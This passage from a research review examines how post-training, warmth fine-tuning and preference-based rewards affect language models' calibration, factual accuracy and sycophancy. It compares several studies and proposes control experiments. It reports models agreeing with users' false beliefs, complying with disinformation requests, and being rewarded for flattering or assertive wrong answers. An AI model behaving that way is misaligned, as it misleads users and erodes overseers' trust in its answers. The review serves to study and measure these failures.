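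The differences between models are large. The total rise was 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B, so there is no fixed price in calibration for turning a base model into an assistant. The small Gemma model is close to the worst possible case. It gets 42% of the questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.42, about what it would score if it were completely certain of every answer. (The paper describes scoring all four options on each question, but that model's Brier score of 0.42 is too high for this at 58% accuracy, so the figures presumably cover only the chosen answer.)

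Post-training can also make confidence depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers varied more from one paraphrase to the next.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next asked the models directly how confident they were, in three ways. They asked whether an answer was correct and measured the token probability of "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

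In this test, the researchers inserted each of the four answer options into the conversation in turn, rather than letting the models choose. Each option appeared either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and the researchers then asked the model for a confidence rating. For a question about the largest planet, the assistant might appear to have answered "Saturn", or the user's message might include both the question and the answer "Saturn".

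Models expressed more confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 when measured by percentages and 27 when measured by phrases. The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that models implicitly treat having given an answer as evidence that it is right.

Since only one option can be correct, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the answers appeared as the user's, the average was lower but still far too high, ranging from 135% to 243%.

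This suggests a simple fix: take the model's answer, present it as part of a user's message and ask for a rating then. It needs no retraining, unlike most of the remedies that researchers have proposed. The average ECE for the six models was as follows:

| How the researchers asked | Base model | Post-trained, answer shown as its own | Post-trained, answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
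| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The fix recovers about half of the lost calibration for the probability of "true" and most of it for percentages. For phrases, the post-trained models end up better calibrated than the base models.

Some of this gain may come from the design of the test. Three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers a model's confidence in all options will tend to reduce its ECE, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the fix also lowered average ECE by between 0.06 and 0.18 when the models judged a single answer on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias on MMLU, with 8 to 22 points more confidence in answers presented as its own.

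The explanation is less certain than the effect. Two of the three prompts changed the wording as well as the position of the answer, asking about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also contrast their result with sycophancy, which would make models more confident in a user's answer. However, the user in their prompts only presents a multiple-choice question "(with answer)" and never claims to believe the answer, so a model could have this ownership bias and still give in to a user who insists.

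### Does asking for confidence avoid the problem?

In the same experiment, post-training worsened the calibration of stated confidence as well as of token probabilities. With the chat template, all six post-trained models had a higher ECE than their base versions, whether confidence was stated as a percentage or as a phrase.

At first sight this contradicts Tian and colleagues, who recommended asking models to state their confidence. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. For each question they compared two measures of the model's confidence, the probability it stated and the share of ten samples that gave its most common answer. For GPT-4, the stated probability had a lower ECE than the sample share, at 0.024 versus 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.201 versus 0.219 on SciQ and 0.350 versus 0.445 on TruthfulQA.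 Asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the ECE further on SciQ, to 0.056, and on TruthfulQA, to 0.198.

But the two studies used different baselines. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampled confidence in the same post-trained model, and did not measure the stated confidence of any base model. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than sampled confidence after post-training and still be less well calibrated than it was before.

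Two studies disagree on whether a model's confidence is better calibrated when it states a percentage or when it is asked whether its answer is true and the probability of "true" is estimated. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068 for stated percentages and 0.164 for the probability of "true". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite order in their post-trained models, with an ECE of 0.61 for percentages and 0.29 for the probability of "true".

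One likely reason is that Tian and colleagues asked about the model's own best guess, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, including those the model would have rejected. A model might give sensible percentages for its own guesses but absurd ones for answers supplied to it. The difference may also come from the models used. Tian and colleagues got mixed results with Llama 2 70B Chat, the only open-weight model in their study, and Claude 1's stated probabilities were worse than its sampled ones on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Neither study's results can distinguish between these explanations.

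Asking a model to state its confidence is therefore reasonable for someone who has only a large commercial chatbot and wants a usable estimate. This does not show that post-training leaves stated confidence intact. The base models in the newer study were also poor at stating percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39, so their stated confidence had less calibration to lose.

### Measurements of frontier models

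The leading companies do not release base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can measure only the post-trained versions. Measurements from 2026 show that these differ a great deal from one another.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, with a stated probability for each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite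 was worst at 0.367.

Post-trained models can also be underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Most of the strong models were underconfident about the unknowable facts, where they gave 25% as their confidence but guessed right more often than that.

Other tests find large gaps between models of similar ability:

- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.
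- *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task itself, but its ECE was 0.27.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model therefore had some idea of which problems it could solve, whether or not its percentages were right.

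We cannot tell from these figures how much calibration a model gained or lost in post-training, because they do not include the base versions. *ConfidenceBench* does suggest that size and reasoning matter. In every family, the larger model of a generation had the lower Brier score, and GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting. Researchers would have to rule out differences like these before blaming a chatbot's tone for its overconfidence.

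### Why these comparisons do not isolate style

Besides a style, post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, solve problems, refuse some requests and use a chat format, and any of these might affect its confidence. In theory, rewarding only correct answers can produce overconfidence, and in the DPO experiment on Qwen3-4B, training on preference pairs with no stylistic content produced miscalibration.

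Some developers release checkpoints from intermediate stages of post-training. OLMo-2, for example, has checkpoints from after SFT and after DPO. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used them to see which stage most reduces the variety of a model's continuations in story writing. SFT caused the largest drop in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO caused the largest in the 13-billion-parameter model (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT). These results measure variety rather than calibration, but if the effect of a stage changes this much between two sizes of one family, the result from a single Mistral lineage may not generalise.

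Even a single post-training stage changes several things at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which also compares OLMo-2 checkpoints, calls such comparisons observational and warns that they do not isolate any one training objective. In its memory test, failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT and barely changed afterwards. SFT therefore made the model much better at the task as well as teaching it to sound like an assistant.

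These comparisons also provide little evidence about factual reliability in the situations where style seems most likely to matter. GPT-4's base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, and the six models tested on MMLU improved. But exam questions don't test how a model responds to someone who is upset or has just stated a false belief. A base model is a poor baseline for such conversations because it has not been trained to hold one. It would be better to compare a finished assistant before and after a change of tone.

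## Experiments that train models to sound warm

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five finished assistants (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o) to sound warmer and counted each one's errors before and after. The warm versions made about 7.4 more errors per 100 questions on average. Shi and colleagues, who attribute the extra errors to distribution shift rather than warmth, later reran part of the experiment with a control that the first study lacked.

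### What happened to the five models

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted these into six kinds, such as factual questions, creative writing and requests for advice, and took equal numbers of each so the models would not learn to be warm on only one kind of task. This left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses. GPT-4o then rewrote every response to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend. It had to preserve the facts, validate the user's feelings and offer comfort, especially with difficult information.

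To check that the training worked, the researchers measured warmth by comparing the probability that GPT-2, a small language model, assigns to a text after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' outputs warmer.

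The researchers tested the models on 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if a relative were asking), and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation from the MASK benchmark. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

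Some of the errors are odd. When asked which war without US participation had the most casualties, the warm GPT-4o said it was special that the user felt comfortable sharing, named World War II, and added that the US had played a significant role in it. Another warm model, asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", according to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary.

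The researchers then added a few words about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot, or what was at stake. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

The original models made more errors when the user suggested a wrong answer. In those cases, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'.

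### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

The paper's abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, yet the average increase was below 10 points on each of the four tasks. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists the gap for each model in each context, averaged over the four tasks, which makes it possible to reconcile the two figures. The table below shows some of those gaps in percentage points, with a simple average of the five models in the last row.

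| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The study covers 90 combinations of model, context and belief. The gap reaches 10 points in about a third of them, and Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B account for 28 of those. The headline range therefore describes the worse cases, mostly in two models. Someone who asks the warm GPT-4o a plain question faces about four extra errors per 100. (The 11-point figure for false beliefs is higher than the 8.6 in the table because it also covers users who are sad, angry and so on.)

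The breakdown also shows that the finding about sadness does not hold for every model. Sadness greatly widened the gap in both Llama models and Qwen-32B but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

### Ruling out other causes

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the extra errors might have nothing to do with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore checked whether the warm models had become less capable in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on the word problems in GSM8K, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The training had therefore not done general damage to four of the five models. However, these tests ask for structured answers, and a model might answer a multiple-choice question correctly but still fail to give the same fact in conversation.

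The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Refusals may also distort the results, because the researchers excluded them from the error count on every task except disinformation. The warm Llama-70B refused 50 of 14,000 medical prompts, compared with 633 for the original. Even if it got all the additional questions wrong, its medical error rate would rise by only about four percentage points. Refusals also can't explain the largest gaps, since the warm Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B refused about as often as the originals, or more often.

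The most important control was training models to sound cold. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the warm responses to be direct, concise and neutral, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the result. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They were lower than the warm models' error rates throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

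This shows that training on these conversations does not have to make a model less accurate. It does not show how much of the warm models' loss came from warmth, because a cold style may itself improve accuracy. Results for Llama-70B suggest that it does: on plain questions, the cold version's error rate was 7.1 points lower than the original's, while the warm version's was 4.8 points higher. The error rate of a version trained on the untouched responses could fall between those two or outside them. Warmth would account for the whole loss if that version matched the original, but for none of it if that version matched the warm one, in which case the cold style would have prevented a loss that the data otherwise cause.

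Qwen-32B's results are harder to attribute to the training data. Its cold version stayed within 1.4 points of the original model in all 18 combinations of context and belief, while its warm version lost between 5 and 28 points. If the data had caused that loss, the cold style would have had to cancel it almost exactly in every combination.

The cold version of GPT-4o is weaker evidence because the researchers trained it at a lower learning rate than the warm version. Cold training on OpenAI's fine-tuning service was unstable at the warm version's rate. The lower rate may have done less damage regardless of style.

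### The untouched control

Shi and colleagues supplied the missing version. Their argument is easiest to follow if the rise in errors after warmth training is split into two parts:

$$E_{\text{warm}}-E_{\text{original}}=(E_{\text{untouched}}-E_{\text{original}})+(E_{\text{warm}}-E_{\text{untouched}})$$

Here $E$ is an error rate, and "untouched" means a model trained on the same conversations without rewriting. The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on the original conversations. The second is the effect of rewriting them to sound warm.

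They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it. The first kept the original responses, the second used the warmth prompt of Ibrahim and colleagues, and the third used an "adaptive tone" that depends on the request. This tone is direct for facts, mathematics and code; firm for correcting a user's mistake; professional for medical, legal and other risky topics; and warm only for emotional or personal messages. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

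The warm versions became more empathetic. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates answers to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, warmth training raised Llama's score by 0.8 and DeepSeek's by 0.9, though Qwen3's barely changed. The untouched versions scored lower than the originals.

The two studies have three question sets in common besides MASK. The changes in accuracy on those, in percentage points, were as follows:

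| Model | TruthfulQA, untouched | TruthfulQA, warm | TriviaQA, untouched | TriviaQA, warm | MedQA, untouched | MedQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

The untouched versions lost an average of 6.3 points and the warm ones lost 5.9. In the equation, the first bracket accounts for the whole loss and the second is about zero. Adaptive tone did not help here either, with an average loss of 5.8 points.

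Shi and colleagues attribute their result to a mismatch between ShareGPT's multi-turn conversations and tests made up of single questions that need a precise answer. The result seriously weakens any inference from a before-and-after comparison that warmth made a small model less accurate.

### How far the two experiments are comparable

Shi and colleagues also trained their models on almost five times as many conversations, counting repeats. They made one pass through 15,870 conversations, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues made two passes through 1,617. Their learning rate was also twice the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for open-weight models. More training on mismatched data should do more damage, and the untouched conversations might have done much less damage with the lighter training used in the first study.

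DeepSeek also strongly affects the averages. It is a reasoning model, and training it on ordinary chat replies may disrupt the reasoning it does before answering. Its score on GSM8K fell from 82% to 55% after untouched training. Without DeepSeek, the average loss on the three shared tests is 5.0 points for untouched training and 6.2 for warm training. That difference is too small to mean much, because with 500 questions in a test, chance alone can easily move the difference between two models by 3 points.

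The untouched and warm datasets differ in more than tone. ChatGPT wrote the untouched responses in 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4o, a later model, rewrote them to be warmer. If the rewriting also improved old or clumsy answers, it could have hidden some of the harm from training for warmth.

The studies also differ in how they score answers. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and on TriviaQA they required an exact match with the reference answer, which can penalise a correct but chatty answer. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple choice in their safety tests because, they say, warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the answer format. Multiple choice also leaves little room for the behaviour that worried Ibrahim and colleagues, such as entertaining a conspiracy theory in a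 friendly way without quite endorsing it.

The two studies differ most in how they test sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer to a factual question. Shi and colleagues used 900 questions in which a user with a described background states an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, and the model then chooses an answer. Most of these questions have no agreed right answer. The original models also sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth training could hardly increase that rate. The experiment therefore barely tests the earlier finding about false beliefs.

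After training on ShareGPT, Qwen-32B's gap was 9.7 points on plain questions and 27.5 when a sad user stated a false belief. A general loss of skill at factual questions does not obviously predict this difference, because the gap should then be roughly the same whoever is asking.

The distribution-shift explanation could still hold if untouched ShareGPT conversations contain many replies in which ChatGPT apologises and gives in to a user, since a model could learn that habit without any warm rewriting. The warm Mistral-Small, for example, answered a plain trivia question by apologising for an earlier "mix-up" and telling the user "You're absolutely right", although the user had not corrected anything. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, training on untouched data made Qwen3 and DeepSeek slightly more sycophantic, by about two points each. Cold rewriting would remove such apologies, which would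 explain why the cold models resisted false beliefs.

### Training on data that match the tests

If the loss comes from a mismatch between the training data and the tests, training on matching data should prevent it. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples from the training portions of ten datasets, most of which closely resemble the tests. It included 900 problems from GSM8K, 500 questions from MedQA and 800 mental-health conversations. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in a warm tone throughout and another in the tone assigned to each source dataset.

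The uniformly warm models lost an average of 0.6 points of accuracy across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, compared with 5.9 after warm training on ShareGPT. A model can evidently train on thousands of warm answers and stay about as accurate on these tests.

The reason is less clear. The new dataset was less than a third the size of the old one, and it gave the models practice on the kinds of question in the tests. That practice could offset harm from warmth as well as harm from mismatch. Shi and colleagues did not train a version on neutral answers to the same questions, so the second bracket of the equation remains unknown for this dataset.

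The models may also have gained little warmth, or even lost some. Their CounselBench scores rose by 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek, and fell by 0.39 for Qwen3. Shi and colleagues consider CounselBench too narrow, so they trained their own empathy evaluators and also used GPT-4o and Gemini as judges. On these six measures, the warm-trained models ranked above both the original and the adaptive versions in 17 of 18 comparisons, but often by small margins. If the gain in warmth was small, the experiment is a weak test of whether warmth reduces reliability.

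One result goes against the title of their paper. On MASK, which they scored by whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three families:

| Model | Original | Uniformly warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

In a typical MASK prompt, the user asks for a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. The warm models complied with such requests more often, even though their training data was well suited to the other tests. With only 125 prompts, Qwen3's nine-point drop could be due to chance, but Llama's 23-point drop is too large to be explained that way.

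This result is the closest in the study to the behaviour that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. Distribution shift explains it only if the new data, which did not draw on MASK, still match it poorly. The comparison with adaptive tone doesn't settle the matter either, because about 15% of the dataset consisted of prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, and the adaptive version answered these firmly. Training on those firm answers, rather than the absence of warmth elsewhere, may have made the adaptive model more honest.

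The ShareGPT results on MASK went in the opposite direction. The warm Llama model scored 42%, compared with 34% for the original, and the warm DeepSeek model scored 57%, compared with 42%. Qwen3's score roughly doubled after every kind of ShareGPT training. Because the scores moved so much in both directions, they are weak evidence for any simple claim about warmth and honesty.

### Emotional users in EMOFACT

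Shi and colleagues also built EMOFACT, a test of whether models stay accurate when the user is emotional. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their test sets and added one sentence expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation, either before or after the question, which gave 13,312 versions. A maths problem might end with the user saying they are drowning in despair, while the problem stays the same.

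The test covered Llama and DeepSeek, each in its original form and after the two kinds of task-aligned training. Warmth training did not make the models noticeably more vulnerable to emotional wording. On TriviaQA, such wording lowered the original Llama's score by 4 points and the warm version's by 5. It lowered the original DeepSeek's score by 4 points and the warm version's by 1. Honesty on MASK rose in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points.

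The largest loss occurred in the original Llama, which had no warmth training. Its accuracy on questions that need medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm Llama lost only 4 points. Sentences placed after the question lowered the original's accuracy by 26 points, compared with 1 point for sentences placed before it.

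Differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that sadness makes warm models worse. Shi and colleagues ran EMOFACT only on the models from the task-aligned experiment, which had lost almost no accuracy, and not on their ShareGPT models, where the extra errors were. Ibrahim and colleagues put the emotional statement before the question and found the largest gap when the sad user also stated a false belief, a combination that EMOFACT doesn't test on factual questions.

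### Rewarding empathy

The theory of reward training suggests that a model rewarded only for empathy will become less accurate as it becomes more empathetic. Shi and colleagues tested this in one preliminary run, training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 emotional messages. Another language model scored each response for understanding and addressing the user's feelings. A smaller part of the reward covered general quality, including accuracy, but the scoring model had no reference answers.

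The CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, MASK fell from 26% to 20%, and the other factual and reasoning scores changed little. Six points is about 30 questions on TriviaQA but only seven or eight on MASK. Like the first study of warmth, this run had no comparison model trained on the same emotional messages with a neutral reward, so it is unclear whether the declines came from rewarding empathy or from the narrow range of training messages.

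### Warmth without any training

A system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation, can make a model sound warm without changing its weights. If accuracy then drops, fine-tuning on mismatched data cannot be the cause.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave warm system prompts to Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B. The effects of prompting were smaller and less consistent than those of training. On plain questions, the warm prompt made Llama-70B 4.4 points more accurate.

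Shi and colleagues found a similar mixture when they compared a warm prompt with one that asked for direct answers and no emotional language:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, minimal prompt | GPT-4o-mini, warm prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, minimal prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 82% | 81% | 74% | 58% |
| MedQA | 76% | 73% | 55% | 43% |
| TriviaQA | 73% | 62% | 66% | 69% |
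| GSM8K | 92% | 85% | 39% | 65% |

With warm instructions, Llama lost 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA, more than it lost on either test after warmth training. Distribution shift from fine-tuning cannot explain these losses, so warm instructions can lower accuracy by themselves, at least in a small model, although part of the loss may come from failing to keep to the multiple-choice format. Such prompts also do more than set a tone. Llama's score on GSM8K rose, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the long prompt helping it organise its reasoning.

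The wording of the instruction strongly affects accuracy. With a prompt that put accuracy first and allowed warmth only where appropriate, Llama scored 80% on TruthfulQA, higher than with the minimal prompt.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) used prompts to give 13 open-weight models agreeable and disagreeable personas. Agreeable personas increased sycophancy in many of the models, strongly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B but much less in others, such as Granite 3.3 2B. In some models, any explicit persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt.

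### Warm answers to disagreeable users

Cheung and Yang suggest a more specific explanation, that a model's behaviour depends on what the warm responses in its training data do. In ordinary conversations, warm replies mostly help cooperative people get what they want, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. If the users in the data were difficult and the replies stayed friendly without giving in, the model might learn warmth without compliance.

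The experiment tested this on four models with three to eight billion parameters, using data from the same ShareGPT source. One version of the data had warm responses, written using the original method. A second changed only the users' messages, making them sound sceptical and blunt. A third combined blunt user messages with responses rewritten to be warm and calming.

The study measured safety by how often the models complied with harmful requests, so it offers no direct evidence about factual errors. Ordinary warmth training made two of the four models more likely than the originals to comply. Training with blunt users and unchanged responses mostly restored safety but did not make the models consistently warmer. Training with blunt users and warm, calming responses made all four models both warmer and safer than the originals.

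The safety scoring was crude because it counted any response without one of the usual refusal phrases as harmful. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third version was significantly better than ordinary warmth training in only three of eight comparisons. Accuracy on MMLU also fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

All versions of the study's training data came from the same collection of conversations, yet the two that produced warm models led to different behavior. Neither warmth alone nor a mismatch between ShareGPT and the tests can explain the difference. Training on warm responses may cause problems mainly when it teaches the model to go along with people. For factual reliability, this remains a hypothesis until someone runs the same comparison on questions that contain false beliefs.

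Training for styles other than warmth can also reduce factual accuracy. *InterviewSim* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on interviews with particular people to imitate them. The trained model matched their personalities slightly better than a model given 100 interview examples in its prompt, but 16.6% of its answers contradicted facts about them, compared with 13.8% for the prompted model. The prompted model had an advantage in this comparison because the facts were in its prompt.

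### An experiment that could decide

The two disputed explanations overlap. Warm responses usually differ more than neutral ones from what the model would have written, so warm rewriting is a kind of distribution shift. A decisive experiment has to separate the effects of the conversations, the new style's distance from the model's own, and the new style's warmth.

Researchers could train five copies of the same model on the same conversations, each with different responses. The first would learn from the original model's own answers, which should barely change it. The second would learn from the unedited ShareGPT responses. The other three would learn from GPT-4o rewrites of the model's own answers, one set in a neutral tone, one in a warm tone, and one in a style that is equally unfamiliar to the model but has no social meaning, such as that of legal contracts. The researchers would check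 the rewrites for changed facts and give every copy the same amount of training.

| Responses used for training | Errors if warmth is the cause | Errors if any unfamiliar style is the cause | Errors if the conversations are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | No change | No change | Rise |
| Neutral rewrite | No change | Little change | Rise |
| Warm rewrite | Rise | Rise | Rise |
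| Contract-style rewrite | No change | Rise | Rise |

Training on the original ShareGPT responses would show whether old or low-quality answers also do harm. Repeating the whole set of experiments with task-aligned questions would show whether a better match removes the harm from warmth training or only offsets it.

The experiments would need to test every copy on plain questions, questions from users who express sadness, questions from users who state a false belief, and questions from users who do both, in free-text and multiple-choice form. If warmth makes a model defer to people, the warm copy should do worst when the user is wrong. The tests would also need more questions. Using about 4,000 instead of 500 would reduce the typical chance variation in the difference between two models from about 3 percentage points to 1. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the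 results vary between runs.

A much cheaper experiment would still be informative. Both teams have released their data, so a researcher could train Qwen-32B on the original 1,617 conversations, without rewriting them, using the settings of Ibrahim and colleagues, and then run their tests. If that model also made about 10 points more errors on plain questions and 27 more with sad users who state false beliefs, warmth would not be needed to explain their most striking result. If it stayed as close to the original model as the cold version did, distribution shift could not explain that result.

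## Experiments that reward confidence, approval and engagement

Warmth fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate friendly answers. Developers can also reward a model for answers that paid raters approve of, that a reward model scores highly or that users give a thumbs-up. Such training could harm accuracy or calibration. It could also teach the model to write wrong answers that are harder for people to catch, which would make approval a worse guide to accuracy as training goes on.

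### What raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people overlook errors in confident text. The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each output. The researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves.

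| Tone of the output | Share in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Share in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the tone where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between their error rates and the crowdworkers' is far too large for that. The cautious outputs had a low error rate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

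A separate group of crowdworkers scored the same outputs for overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the text sounded. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this does not prove that raters reward the tone itself. But a reward model trained on such scores would learn the association either way.

Raters also tend to favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, although no single feature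 changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then tested how Anthropic's reward model for training Claude 2 scored responses to 266 misconceptions that a user might state. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates how much the model rewards agreement, because the sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare correction gave no explanation. The sycophantic response usually scored below a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

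Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, that model agreed less often with users' wrong answers. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so raters' preferences cannot be the only cause.

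Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a measure that distinguishes deserved from undeserved agreement. They had Gemini 3 Flash grade how far each response validated the user's claim in three collections of human preferences: the Anthropic data, votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which gathered choices from people in five countries. Many pairs of responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters picked the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

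Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the results depended on who was voting. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. The margin was 3 points in the Anthropic data and 2 points in the opposite direction in Community Alignment. People therefore do not always reward flattery, but Chatbot Arena voters seem to reward it when it does the most harm. Even a slight preference can matter, because reward training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

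### Reward models and stated confidence

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of whole texts. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated confidence more cleanly by adding only a number to the end of each response. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response.

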